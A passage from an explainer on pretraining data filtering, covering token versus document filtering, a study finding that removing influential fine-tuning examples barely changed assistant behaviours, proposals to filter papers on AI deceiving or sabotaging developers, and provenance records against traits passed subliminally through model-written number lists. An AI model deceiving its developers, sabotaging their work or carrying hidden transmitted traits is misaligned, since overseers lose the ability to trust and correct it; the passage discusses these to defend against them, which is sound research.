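The Anthropic experiment also shows that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at sorting harmful from harmless documents in a test set written by a language model. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

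### Removing words instead of whole documents

Dangerous details may take up only a few sentences of a useful paper. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. They removed medical tokens in two ways. The first excluded the tokens from the training objective, so the model saw them but did not learn to predict them. The second also replaced them with a blank marker.

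They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage to medical ability as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

For the largest model, training was slowed by a factor of about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The measure somewhat favours token filtering, because it is based on how well the model predicts the kind of token left out of its training. But the largest filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Of these, the token-filtered model gave correct written answers to health questions about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

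Token filtering can remove part of a paper, which a source filter cannot do because every sentence in the paper has the same source. However, token filtering has been tested only with an entire profession's knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and separating weapons-related virology from the rest of virology may be harder.

Developers of biological models already filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. It is still unknown whether the results from language models apply to biological models.

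### Removing the documents behind a behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering has been more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can develop a tendency such as rudeness without any precise knowledge.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 example conversations. They chose seven behaviours that became more common, including using bold type, giving left-leaning answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They scored how much each example contributed to each behaviour using several methods, which included having a language model read every example, examining the Olmo model's internal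 activity, and estimating each example's effect on the Olmo model's parameters. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and trained the model again.

For every behaviour except refusal, removing the highest-scoring examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 50 of the 25,000 examples paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the 2,500 highest-scoring examples did not make the model use such phrases less often. Training only on programming problems also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had a general assistant character from earlier training, and that almost any set of conversations would bring it out.

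They ran a control with a known bad source to check that their scoring methods worked at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
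|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Estimated effect on parameters | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

The source label gave a perfect filter because all the harm came from one dataset. A language model reading the text filtered almost as well because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. The seven behaviours, however, did not come from any single dataset, and the examples that caused them may have looked ordinary.

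The negative result has weaknesses. Rosser and Lee used a small sample of the data and LoRA instead of full training. They report that deleting all bold markers from the training text did not reduce bold type. A reader who quickly tried to repeat this replied that the deletion did help when applied to the right part of the data. The reader also found bold type in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, so the two tests may have used different questions. Filtering was somewhat more effective when Rosser and Lee started from a model at an earlier stage of training.

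Influential documents did matter in a test described in Ai2's *Olmo capability tracing*. Researchers made Olmo 3 unlearn the literary texts that had most influenced its social reasoning, and its score on questions about social situations fell further than when it unlearned random texts from the same category. Social reasoning may depend on particular kinds of writing in a way that an assistant's manners do not, though unlearning text also differs from training without it.

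### Filtering writing about AI

Some researchers want to remove text that could teach a model how AI systems misbehave or how people test them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive its developers or sabotage their work, along with documents that encourage such behavior. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on measuring the amount of AI safety discussion in popular datasets, with the aim of training models without it. One purpose is to test whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on predictions that AI will do so.

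Both proposals select text by topic rather than by site. Blocking a few forums where safety researchers write would be simpler, but it would miss the same ideas published elsewhere. Filtering by topic is difficult, though, because a paper that explains how to detect deception usually has to describe deception.

If the distinction between facts and tendencies holds, such a filter should be better at keeping knowledge of a particular test out of a model than at making the model honest. The filter would be of little use if the model can search the web, since *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models readily use information given in a prompt.

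### Records of model-written data

A content filter can find a dangerous passage in a journal that every source filter would accept, but it is a poor defence against a trait hidden in lists of numbers. To guard against that, a developer needs to know which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it was given. Few readers could work this out from the text later, so whoever generates the text has to record it at the time.

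| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and its base model | Finding text by a close relative of the model in training |
| System prompt and earlier fine-tuning | Checking which traits the writer had |
| Each prompt, stored with its answer | Having another model write a replacement |
| Random seed and sampling settings | Reproducing a batch that causes trouble |
| Original page, if the model rewrote one | Applying source filters and tracing errors |
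| Filters applied | Knowing which visible signs of a trait are already gone |

The random seed used to generate the numbers belongs on the list because Nief and colleagues found that it affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used to train the student. Two batches generated by the same teacher with the same instructions can therefore have quite different effects.

The record also has to cover the teacher's own training data, because the teacher may have picked up a trait from another model. A dataset's name is not enough to trace that history, just as it was not enough to trace a licence. Chatbot text that people have posted on the web usually has no record.

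Even a complete record lists only the traits that someone gave the teacher deliberately or has already noticed. A developer could look for others as the experiments did, by training one student on the teacher's text and a control student on text from a different model, then comparing their behaviour. Both students should start from the same base model as the planned model and be tested with the system prompt that the finished model will have. This would still find only the traits that the developer thought to test for.
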